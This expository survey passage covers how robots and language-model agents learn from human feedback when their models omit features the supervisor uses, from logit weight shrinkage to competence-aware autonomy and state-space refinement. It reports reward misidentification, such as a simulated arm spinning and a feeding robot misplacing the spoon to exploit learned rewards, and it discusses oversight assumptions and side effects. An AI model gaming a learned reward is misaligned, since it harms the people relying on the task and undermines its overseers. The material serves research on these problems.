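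According to Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, the first straightforward derivation of this effect came from Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, although their main concern was something else. They called the ratio of the new weight to the old one the rescaling factor. For an unrelated omitted feature with weight $\beta_z$, it is

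$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29 + \beta_z^2\,\mathrm{var}(z)}}$$

For the two routes, $\beta_z = 3$ and $\mathrm{var}(z) = 1$, so $\lambda$ is 0.52 and the formula predicts a weight of about 1.03. The exact weight is 0.54, about half of that. The formula accounts for the larger variance of the noise but not for its changed shape. Visibility adds either 3 or −3, so the combined noise has two humps instead of the bell-shaped curve that the model assumes.

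Cramer found a milder version of this discrepancy in simulations with 3,000 choices each. The formula predicted that the weight would shrink to 0.70 of its true value, but it shrank to 0.665 when the omitted feature had a normal distribution and to 0.605 when the feature had two values. Many features that matter at a crosswalk have two values, such as whether there is a bend or it is dark, so designers who rely on the formula may underestimate how much the weights shrink.

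Mood illustrates the shrinkage with invented data on university admission. In the data, intelligence and sex are unrelated, but both affect admission. The weight on intelligence is 0.99 when the model includes sex and 0.80 when it does not. Mood does not regard the smaller weight as an error, because it describes how admission varies with intelligence across the whole population. The larger weight is closer to the effect of intelligence for a particular boy or girl.

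The supervisor is 26 percentage points more likely to pick a route if it is the faster one, whether the views are good, bad or averaged over both. A model without visibility gets this figure right on the mixed streets. Cramer's simulations also show that the average effect on probability hardly changes when a model omits a feature, even where the weight shrinks by 40 per cent. The shrinkage therefore doesn't matter for a system that only needs to forecast her answers in familiar conditions, like the campus robot that asks before it crosses, but it is a problem for a system that treats the weight as a measure of what she wants.

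Omitting a feature can distort the trade-offs between the remaining ones, even when a system learns all its weights from the same choices, because the weights may not shrink in proportion. Mood notes that an unrelated omission does not change the direction of an effect or which feature has the largest one. But suppose the supervisor also prefers smooth roads, with a weight of 1, and smoothness is unrelated to both speed and visibility. The same calculation without visibility gives 0.65 for speed and 0.44 for smoothness. Speed still has the larger weight, but it now counts about one and a half times as much as smoothness instead of twice as much. A robot with these weights would give up too much speed for a smooth road.

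Adding every available feature seems safe when data are plentiful and the model has the right form. According to its abstract, *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models*, a paper on choice models in transport research, concludes that superfluous variables leave estimates of the correct weights consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as data accumulate, whereas missing variables can change them. Experiments on learned rewards show how much can go wrong when data are limited or the model's form is wrong.

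### Causal confusion in learned rewards

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner credits a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. It can happen even when the real cause is among the learner's inputs. If the cause is missing from those inputs, the learner cannot choose the correct feature.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied both situations with simulated robot arms. A computer program compared pairs of movements according to a known "true" reward, and a neural network learned a reward from these comparisons. Each robot then learned by trial and error to maximise the learned reward. One arm had to reach a target, another to feed a patient with a spoon, and the third to scratch an itch.

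With 52,326 comparisons and all the necessary information available, the learned rewards ranked new pairs of movements correctly 93 to 98 per cent of the time, but the robots trained on those rewards still mostly failed.

| Task | Correct rankings of new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
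| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with good performance in the training data, and the learned reward was 45 for spinning and 3.4 for proper reaching. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In most of the training data the spoon approached from the front, so a smaller signed distance (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) was correlated with better feeding. The robots' own behaviour broke these correlations, without any change in their surroundings, because doing so increased the learned reward.

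A further experiment by Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model. When the model had all the features that mattered, the feeding robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. That is far above the 60 per cent in the main experiment, so the exact level is only a rough guide. Without the food information, success fell to 4 per cent. As in the avenue case, the learned reward gave one feature, the spoon's closeness to the mouth, credit that belonged to another, the food. It also put too much weight on some joint movements irrelevant to the task. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

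A robot that also could not observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99 per cent of the time. It could feed someone without observing the food, so that information was necessary only for learning from the comparisons why one movement was better than another. Checking that a robot has the sensors for its task therefore doesn't show that it has the features to interpret feedback about the task.

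A feature can be missing in practice even when the system could in principle compute it from its inputs. In the scratching task, the reward model received all the measurements that define a successful scratch, including contact, force and the previous contact point, but it never combined them properly, even with more data or a larger network. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

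Extra features also caused harm. The reaching arm performed worse the more irrelevant joint angles and speeds remained in its reward model. The theory for transport models assumes unlimited data and the right form of model, so this result is consistent with it. A neural network trained on a limited range of movements has neither, and the trial-and-error stage then leads the arm to movements for which the reward model had no data. Deleting irrelevant features did not help the feeding robot, because its main error involved a relevant feature.

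A program generated all the labels, so the experiments do not show how often such failures occur with human evaluators. Accuracy on further comparisons of the same kind proved a poor test of a learned reward. When Tien and colleagues added random errors to the labels, one reward model with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse robot behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent.

### Later work on the same problem

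*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) reproduces the problem in a set of small grid-world tasks. In one, an agent must fetch a key. Most keys are yellow during training, but they can be any colour in the test. In the tasks where training and test differ, the misleading arrangement appears with 90 per cent probability, much like the avenues. The exceptions help because the learner can observe both the key and its colour, so approval for a non-yellow key shows that the key matters rather than the colour. When the real cause is missing from the learner's model, the same exceptions look like random mistakes by the evaluator.

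Their method searches for the most informative comparisons and sorts the behaviours into a single ranking. Average scores rose from 3.5 to 7.2 on one task with a shifting goal, but only from 10.6 to 11.5 on the key task. Every method did badly on a task of finding the right door. Each result is based on five runs, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a simulated arm should pick up the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was red without exception. A reward model trained on images ranked 83.3 per cent of pairs correctly. After the colours were swapped, it ranked only 16.7 per cent correctly, as one would expect if it had learned to rank by colour alone.

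Two changes improved accuracy with swapped colours. The first was to train a single reward model on four tasks. The larger cube was blue in two of them, so colour no longer indicated the right cube in every task. This raised accuracy to 53.3 per cent. The second was to attach a reason to each preference, "the cube is larger", and to train the model so that the part of its internal representation that matched the reason accounted for the preference. Together the changes brought accuracy to 96 per cent. Hwang and colleagues generated both the preferences and the reasons with a program, so every reason was true and relevant, which cannot be expected of a busy supervisor. The size of the cubes was also visible in the images, and giving reasons cannot make up for a feature that is missing from the robot's inputs.

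Language models learn from comparisons between answers, where length is the best-known suspected proxy for what people want. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) adapts the causal diagram of Tien and colleagues and treats length as a factor that varies closely with what people want from an answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds stylistic bias and proposes that a reward should stay the same when only such attributes change. Somebody must then decide which attributes are irrelevant, and a reader in a hurry may have good reason to care about length.

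*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which comparisons reveal what causes a preference. The features must capture everything that affects the evaluator's judgement, so this condition fails if visibility is missing. Every combination of features must also occur. In the parkland no pair differs in visibility, so even a system that recorded it could not learn its weight there. Finally, no hidden factor may affect both which options a person sees and how she judges them, as can happen when medical experts write their own questions and also prefer technical answers.

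Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that researchers intervene in data collection instead of using whatever comparisons turn up. On campus, the designers could choose pairs in which speed was unrelated to the view, even if they never recorded the view. That would correct the sign of the weight learned in the alleys and remove the inflation in the weight learned on the avenues. But both systems would then learn the same weight as on the mixed streets, 0.54, which has the right sign but is about a quarter of the right size.

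## What a system does when its objective leaves something out

A wrong weight on speed does little harm while a system only predicts its supervisor's answers. Once the system acts on that weight, it favors situations that score well on the features in its objective, often sacrificing those the objective omits. The simulated arm that learned to spin instead of reaching did this while following a learned reward. But an omission can do harm even when every weight in the objective is correct, because time, space and attention are limited.

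### A robot with ten hours a day

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person values $L$ attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The robot's objective includes only $J < L$ of them and increases with each one. Every attribute uses resources from a limited total. The robot changes the world gradually until its objective is as high as the resources allow.

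A small example shows the effect. Suppose a campus robot has ten hours a day to divide between delivering packages ($x$ hours) and waiting for pedestrians ($y$ hours). The university's utility is

$$U = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 10,$$

so the first hours of each activity matter most. The designers reward only $x$. At first the robot is far too timid and spends nine hours waiting.

| Hours delivering | Hours waiting | Utility |
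|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The objective works well until the robot reaches five hours of deliveries. A designer who stopped testing there would have no reason to change it. By nine hours, all of the improvement is gone. In the last row, the robot waits for pedestrians for only 36 seconds a day. Its score on its own objective rises with each row of the table, but utility falls without limit as the waiting time approaches zero.

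Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best solution gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.07 for each and nothing for the other two, a total of 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting value, whichever two attributes the objective includes. The loss is finite here because the sum of the squares is limited.

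### When the loss has no limit

The paper's main theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited loss. It concerns the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$. If, for every $u$, this set is *compact* (here, closed and bounded), then maximising any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility down to any given $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some $u$, a robot could maximise at least one incomplete objective without this result.

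Compactness means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This depends partly on the limit on resources. If the campus robot could add delivery hours without taking them from waiting, rewarding deliveries alone would do no harm. Compactness also requires that exchanging one attribute for another eventually stops being worthwhile. If the university's utility were $x + y$, every way of dividing the day would be worth 10, and a robot that never waited would be no worse for it.

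Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the typical case using *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the ten-hour example, the sensitivities are $1/x$ and $1/y$. With nine hours of deliveries and one of waiting, a little extra waiting is worth nine times as much as the same amount of extra delivery time. The theorem's condition holds if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Many things that people value have diminishing returns. Separate contributions are a stronger assumption, since visibility, for example, matters more to the supervisor when there is traffic.

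Disaster also requires that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If a campus rule guarantees one hour of waiting, utility can't drop below 2.20, however hard the robot pursues deliveries. A crude lower limit can therefore prevent disaster even if nobody knows the right balance, but setting one requires knowing which attribute needs it.

Finally, the theorem is about a robot that pursues its objective to the end. A robot that stops at seven hours of deliveries leaves the university with a value of 3.04, well above where it started. The theorem doesn't show when a real system would start to do harm, or whether it would reach that point.

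### Two remedies and their assumptions

The first remedy is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the robot improves the attributes the objective names while keeping all the others constant. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain. If the campus robot starts with three hours of deliveries, five of waiting and two idle, it can move only the idle hours to deliveries, which raises utility from 2.71 to 3.22. If it starts with one hour of deliveries and nine of waiting, it can't improve, because each extra delivery hour would have to come from waiting.

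This remedy requires the robot to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult. A robot that doesn't measure visibility has no direct way to keep it constant.

In the second remedy, the person revises the objective at regular intervals. She names the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, lets the robot work for a short time, and then checks again. In the example, she would reward deliveries at first, when they are worth nine times as much as waiting, and stop the robot when the two are worth the same, at five hours each.

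This depends on several assumptions. The person must see the state of the world and know which attributes matter most to her. The robot must change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and must not stop her from changing its objective. It must also be *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to to improve a named one. Without this last assumption, a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before the first review, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

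The two remedies achieve more together than alone. At each review, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant while moving resources between those two. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. But the combination depends on the assumptions of both remedies, and a supervisor who doesn't realise that the robot's model leaves out visibility is unlikely to name it at the next review.

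### Learned objectives and more capable systems

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to objectives that a system learns from people's choices. They consider any fixed objective that rewards outcomes rather than actions. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $v$, which is no higher than the best that a system with no information could achieve, such as an untrained neural network. To keep a very capable system above this threshold, the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants:

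$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

The number $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. The number $\varepsilon$ is close to the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and the divergence $D$ grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the required amount of information would be prohibitive, but this depends heavily on the numbers. With $v = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, the formula gives a minimum of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. The minimum becomes prohibitive if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but a supervisor's refusal at one blind corner reveals quite a lot about the next. An extension allows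 for groups of outcomes with the same value, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

They also prove that a poor objective can still be useful if the system's capability is limited by the right amount, as in the first few rows of the ten-hour table. Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its original behaviour. Limiting capability also limits the good the system can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest research on objectives that the system keeps updating from feedback.

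### Side effects of incomplete models

Real omissions are usually less dramatic. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) surveys undesired effects that occur alongside a system's intended ones. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive through a puddle and soak a pedestrian. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. Another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor.

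A system can have the right objective and still fail because it lacks other information. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the software didn't include the information that edging forward would startle the birds. Engineers later added this information.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties.

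| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | splashing a pedestrian; missing a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | reversible or not | marks on a wall; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | avoidable or not | every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | common or rare | a robot dirties rugs in a building full of them |
| Stochasticity | certain or probabilistic | a robot that slips scratches the wall one time in five |
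| Observability | full, partial or none | a robot detects a scratch but has no information that it is unwelcome |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or not | seagulls block the car; splashing does not |

Whether a side effect prevents a system from completing its task matters most when the objective leaves that effect out. If it does prevent the task, the failure appears in the system's own records. But a car that soaks a pedestrian still arrives on time, so its designers may learn of the problem only from complaints.

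The methods for avoiding side effects differ mainly in who supplies the missing information.

| Method | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting the objective | the system treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer meant | does not scale to large, complex settings |
| Learned penalty | feedback supplies a penalty, and the system gives up a set amount of performance to reduce it | unsuitable for safety-critical harm, because the task comes first |
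| Locked features | the system leaves doubtful features unchanged and asks a person if no such plan exists | the system stops if side effects are unavoidable |
| Penalty for change | the system compares the world with a baseline, such as its initial state | may penalise harmless or welcome changes |
| Inference from the initial state | the system assumes people have already arranged their surroundings as they like them | requires knowledge of how the surroundings change |
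| Preserving other goals | the system earns a reward for keeping future tasks possible | the system must represent whatever those tasks need |
| Changing the surroundings | a person adapts the environment to the robot | requires an adaptable environment and an active helper |

The learned penalty, which the same three researchers developed in another paper, suits the puddle case. If the fastest route takes ten minutes and the engineers allow two minutes of slack, the car will take a dry route of twelve minutes but not one of thirteen. If every route is wet, the car can still choose the one that splashes the fewest people, whereas a system with locked features would refuse to drive. Refusing would be better for a car that might injure someone.

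Locking features and penalising change are practical versions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy. They share its weakness, because a system can't lock a feature or penalise changes to it if it doesn't represent that feature. With the learned penalty, the system has to detect only the conditions that lead to the side effect, and a person can judge the effect itself. Changing the surroundings requires the least from the robot. If the university moved the crosswalk away from the bend, for example, the robot wouldn't need a visibility feature. Asking people for help also avoids many side effects, but a robot that asks too often wastes their time.

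When the survey appeared, researchers had tested most of these methods only in simple simulated worlds, so there was little evidence of how they compared in practice. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of real incidents partly for this reason.

### What users leave unsaid to language-model agents

Users give an agent built on a language model a new objective with each request, and they state few of the things they care about. The model may fill some of the gaps with common sense acquired in training. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests how well 16 models fill such gaps in 205 scenarios based on actions available on an iPhone. The unstated requirements concern accessibility, privacy, irreversible harm and the general context of a request.

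In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The user doesn't mention that the phone plays stereo sound, so each person would hear only one channel, or that the balance is set far to the right. The agent can find both in the settings. It passes if it connects the AirPods, switches to mono sound, centres the balance and leaves the podcast playing. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must restart it. GPT-5 met all four criteria. Across 11 models, agents turned on mono sound 89 per cent of the time but centred the balance as well only 11 per cent of the time.

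One language model drafts a scenario and another attempts it. After each success, the first model makes the scenario harder, until an attempt fails or the process reaches a set limit. An author then edits the result, and two other experts check that an agent could discover the requirements and that users would generally share them. A scenario enters the test only if at least one leading model scores 70 per cent or less on it and at least one meets every criterion.

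Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the agent met each criterion. The agent passes a scenario only if it meets all of them. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of scenarios, although on average it met 72.7 per cent of the criteria in each. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 per cent, and the smallest model tested passed 4.9 per cent. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also gave six models extra reasoning time, which changed their pass rates by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points.

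Many failures occurred because agents didn't check the situation before acting. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned them on for the phone. But the sound was playing through an Apple TV with its own caption settings, which a single query would have revealed. When a user asked agents to archive old documents, 68 per cent of them didn't check whether any documents were awaiting legal review. In the terms used for the campus robot, these agents had access to the missing feature but did not use it.

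The pass rates don't show how often agents fail on everyday requests, because the selection process removed every scenario that all the leading models passed. Some scenarios also test knowledge of Apple's software, such as which languages its live captions support. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe the simulated phone as deterministic, but Claude Opus 4.5 exactly reproduced its earlier response to a repeated action only 93 per cent of the time. Both authors work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that may benefit if developers conclude that their models need more human-made training data.

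Newer models have done slightly better. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in March, covers 30 models on the same scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 53.2 per cent when it uses more reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 45.9 per cent at the same setting. The margins of error are nearly seven points either way, so the order of these models is uncertain. Some of the improvement may also come from how the scenarios were chosen, since nobody had filtered them for ones that Opus 4.6 fails.

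Agents in this test could not ask the user questions, which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter justify by pointing to assistants that work in the background. They could only look around, and instructing an agent to do that more purposefully seems to help a little. *AURA* (2026) describes an agent that estimates the need behind a question before deciding what to look up. Someone who asks where a colleague is, for example, may want to know whether she is free to talk. On 100 test questions, making this estimate raised the agent's coverage of such needs by 0.07 compared with an agent that skipped it.

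## Detecting a missing feature from inconsistent feedback

A supervisor may approve some crossings and refuse others in what the robot records as the same situation. If she normally applies the same standard, these mixed answers suggest that she is responding to something outside the robot's model. Basich and colleagues used this idea to develop a method that requires no extra work from the supervisor. It searches the feedback a robot has already collected for situations in which her answers are hard to predict, then tests whether one of the robot's unused features would explain them.

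### Four levels of autonomy

The method extends the *competence-aware system*, a planning model for robots and cars that rely on a human supervisor (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, 2020). Besides a task model and a feedback model, such a system has an *autonomy model*, which lists the levels of autonomy at which the robot can carry out an action, the cost of each level, and the levels the robot may use in each situation. A law against autonomous driving in school zones, for example, would remove some levels there. The planner chooses each action together with its level of autonomy.

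| Level | What the human does | Possible signals | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | carries out the action | none | the result depends on the human |
| Verified autonomy | answers before the robot acts | approval, disapproval | the robot acts if she approves and otherwise stays put |
| Supervised autonomy | watches, ready to take over | override, no signal | she completes the action if she overrides |
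| Unsupervised autonomy | nothing | none | the robot acts alone |

The *competence* of the system for an action $a$ in state $s$ is the cheapest level of autonomy, given the supervisor's true pattern of feedback:

$$\chi(s, a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q\big(s, (a, l); \lambda^{H}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the expected cost of reaching the goal, including the cost of the supervisor's time, and $\lambda^H$ gives the true probability of each signal. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the supervisor. If she wrongly believes that the robot can't open a door, her refusals lower its competence just as a weak motor would. The level with the lowest expected cost is usually the highest one she allows, but a level that leads to frequent overrides can have a higher expected cost than asking her first.

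The robot has to estimate $\lambda^H$ from her feedback. It starts with cautious levels and needs her permission before it tries a new level. In an early campus simulation, a robot that repeated the same delivery asked for approval before 46 per cent of its actions on the first run. By run 150 it carried out 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to the human. It learned this from about 275 feedback signals.

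### Why a system can settle on too low a level

Basich and colleagues call a system *level-optimal* if it uses the most efficient level of autonomy in every state. They prove that a system becomes level-optimal in the limit if it keeps encountering every situation and can reach the right level through levels that the supervisor allows. But if a robot's model is poor, its most efficient level may still be needlessly low. For example, a robot might be able to open push doors but not pull doors, and have a model that does not distinguish the two. The supervisor correctly approves only the push doors, so her answers appear random given the robot's model.

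*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a later simulation of a car in which the human's cost was 10 for taking control, 2 for answering a request and 1 for supervising. A refusal added 3 and an override added 10. Suppose the same costs apply to doors, half of the doors are push doors, and the supervisor opens a door herself whenever she refuses.

| Level | Push door | Pull door | Average, if the robot can't tell them apart |
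|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Verified | 2 | 15 | 8.5 |
| Supervised | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Unsupervised | 0 | not allowed | not allowed |

A robot that cannot distinguish push doors from pull doors settles on supervised autonomy for all of them, at an average cost of 6. It cannot operate unsupervised without the supervisor's permission. In the car simulations, permission required an override probability below 15 per cent in ordinary driving and below 5 per cent in a dangerous manoeuvre. The supervisor therefore watches the robot open push doors that it could open alone, and more feedback only confirms that she overrides it half the time. If the model included the type of door, the robot would open push doors unsupervised and leave pull doors to her, for an average cost of 5. It could reduce the average cost further by choosing routes with push doors.

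If fewer than one door in ten were a push door, human control would be the optimal level for every door. The robot would then have no more approvals or overrides to record at doors, where its model was wrong.

### The refinement algorithm

The remedy is *iterative state space refinement*, which adds unused features to the model one step at a time. It relies on two definitions. A state is *indiscriminate* if, for at least one action, the feedback model gives every signal a probability of at most $1 - \delta$ (95 per cent when $\delta = 0.05$). A *discriminator* is an unused feature, or a group of them, that improves the predictions by at least a chosen margin $\alpha$ when added to the model.

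In the version that Basich and colleagues tested on the campus robot, each round has seven steps:

1. Pick an indiscriminate state in which the robot has tried the doubtful action at least 30 times. Stop if there is none.
2. Split all the recorded feedback, with three quarters for training and one quarter for validation.
3. Rank the unused features by their correlation with the feedback in that state, and keep the top $k$.
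4. Train a new feedback model with each of these candidates added.
5. Compare the new models on the validation data and select the best.
6. Check that it beats the current model by at least $\alpha$ and leaves no previously well-predicted state indiscriminate.
7. Add the feature and update the system's plans.

Suppose the supervisor has approved half the robot's requests to open a closed door and refused the other half. The robot also has records of each door's size and colour, but its model uses neither. For each value $v$ of a feature $F$, the ranking takes the strongest correlation with any signal $\sigma$, ignoring its sign, and averages these over the values:

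$$\text{score}(F) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\big|\mathrm{corr}(v, \sigma)\big|$$

If she approved every light door and refused every heavy one, size scores 1. If 80 per cent of the light doors and 20 per cent of the heavy ones are blue and the rest are green, colour scores 0.6. The algorithm therefore tests size first, and the situation with a 50/50 split becomes two situations, each with a predictable answer.

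Later versions replaced the minimum of 30 visits with a statistical test, which calculates how probable the recorded answers would be if the supervisor had one correct answer and usually gave it. This can flag a possible missing feature much earlier. If she gave the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, her answers to ten requests would split evenly only about six times in 100,000.

The threshold that Basich and colleagues report for the campus experiment, $\delta = 0.95$, cannot be right as printed. Their definition requires $\delta$ to be below $1 - 1/|\Sigma|$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of possible signals, so with four signals the limit is 0.75. At $\delta = 0.95$, a state would be indiscriminate only if every signal had a probability of at most 5 per cent. Four such probabilities cannot add up to 100 per cent, so the algorithm would always stop at its first step. Since the algorithm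 did find features, the program presumably required 95 per cent confidence, which corresponds to $\delta = 0.05$.

Even that threshold is close to the noise in the simulation, where 5 per cent of the feedback was random. Half the random answers to a yes-or-no request are correct by chance, so 97.5 per cent of answers are correct. If the system simply counted answers, two wrong ones in 30 would make a fully explained state look indiscriminate, which would happen about 17 per cent of the time. These false alarms waste computation but should do little other harm, because a feature that explains nothing is unlikely to pass validation.

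### Results on the simulated campus

At first, the simulated robot's model included only the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The supervisor's feedback also depended on visibility, a door's size, and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. Two other features, a door's colour and whether a street was one-way, did not affect her feedback and served as decoys. In one building, colour matched size exactly, and street type matched visibility at every crosswalk but one. The algorithm tested only the top-ranked feature in each round.

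When the robot delivered packages between random rooms, the system with refinement reached the right level of autonomy in nearly 100 per cent of states, averaged over ten trials. A system without refinement improved by only a few percentage points and asked for help as often as before. Basich and colleagues report that the algorithm added only features that the supervisor used. It could reject the decoys because the robot worked all over the campus and encountered exceptions. A robot that worked only in the building where colour matched size could not have told which of the two mattered.

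In a second experiment, the robot repeated a single delivery. The unmodified system used the right level in fewer than 40 per cent of the states it visited, more than 40 points below the refined one. But the refined system never found the missing crosswalk feature. The route included only one crosswalk, whose visibility never changed, so the system had no variation to correlate with the supervisor's answers. Her answers there probably also looked consistent, because with visibility fixed they depended only on traffic, which the robot already represented. The omission would matter once the robot took a new route and applied what it had learned to a blind crosswalk.

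In 2021, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues repeated the random deliveries in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, but the supervisor now also considered pedestrian traffic, which the robot could not measure. Over 200 deliveries, the algorithm added door size, opening mechanism, visibility and, as a stand-in for pedestrian traffic, the time of day. The refined system reached the right level in roughly 100 per cent of all states and over 90 per cent of visited ones. The visited states are a better test than the whole map. About 93 per cent of all states were already at the right level before any learning, because most places on the map had no obstacle.

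A TurtleBot3, a small physical robot, demonstrated the method with push and pull doors. It first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. Once its model included door type, it went through a push door instead, but then tried another pull door because it did not yet have enough data to tell whether door type mattered or only the particular door the person had refused. After one more refusal, it took a longer route through push doors alone. The map was small and the rule simple, so the demonstration mainly shows that the method can run on a real machine.

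The simulations were also fairly easy tests of feature selection. In the first, three of the five unused features mattered. A real robot may record hundreds of measurements, many of which would match a few dozen answers by chance. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that raw sensor data would be noisier and take more computation to search than their simple, labelled features.

### Cars and their drivers

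In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype automated car. They measured how strongly each of 11 features in the car's model correlated with three types of override. The correlations differed considerably between the drivers. One feature correlated at −0.15 with one type of override for the first driver and at +0.26 for the second. Basich and colleagues report that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in either direction, but their figures for the second driver include −0.41 and −0.55.

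Basich and colleagues take the weak correlations as a sign that the car's model omitted some of the drivers' reasons. That is plausible, but the correlations alone do not establish it. A driver may combine several features that the model does include in a way that gives each a low correlation, or may react inconsistently. The data do support their other conclusion, that a single feedback model will not suit every driver.

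Another example from the article shows why such features are easy to omit. An automated car waits behind a parked truck until the oncoming lane is clear. Waiting is safe, but the person in the car takes over because other cars have queued behind her. The queue does not affect whether the overtaking manoeuvre will succeed, so engineers have no technical reason to include it in the planning model.

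The researchers tested refinement with simulated people who followed fixed rules of this kind. A "cautious" driver took control in snow and on rainy nights, a "conscientious" one responded to cars waiting behind, and a "rushed" one disliked delays. In one test, the car drove around a simplified map of Amherst, Massachusetts, and the system could choose from six unused features, including the weather and whether a vehicle was alongside. This test used the cautious and conscientious drivers. For both, the refined system reached the right level in every state it visited and added only features the driver used.

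The second test was the manoeuvre around a parked vehicle, with all three drivers. The refined system got the level right in all or nearly all visited states after fewer than 50 signals. Without refinement, the system handed control to the human in a large share of situations, including some where she would have let the car continue. It then received no more feedback, as in the calculation with few push doors. A refinement algorithm could still use the conflicting answers already recorded, if there were enough of them.

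### What the convergence proof requires

Basich and colleagues also propose that no state remains indiscriminate in the limit. They assume that the human and the robot share the same finite set of features, that the human is consistent apart from a small amount of noise, and that the robot keeps encountering every combination of state and action. The later papers allow the robot to have features that the human ignores, but it still needs every feature that she uses.

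That premise failed in the 2021 simulation, where the robot could not measure pedestrian traffic, but the time of day was an adequate substitute. It would also fail if the supervisor noticed a driver's gesture that no sensor detects. When an explanation is missing from its list, the algorithm either finds no candidate that passes validation or adds the best substitute, which may stop working when conditions change. It does not report in either case that the explanation is missing.

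Even a careful supervisor may give different feedback in June than in January, because people's willingness to let a robot act depends on what they have seen it do before. Basich and colleagues expect her feedback to stabilise as long as the robot's abilities stay the same. In a separate test of the basic system, without missing features, they simulated a person whose consistency started at 60 per cent and rose by 10 points after every trip. The system still learned the right levels, about as quickly as with a steady 90 per cent. When consistency stayed at 80 per cent, learning took roughly twice as many signals. These results suggest that the system can learn the levels from noisy feedback, but the test didn't examine whether refinement also works with such feedback.

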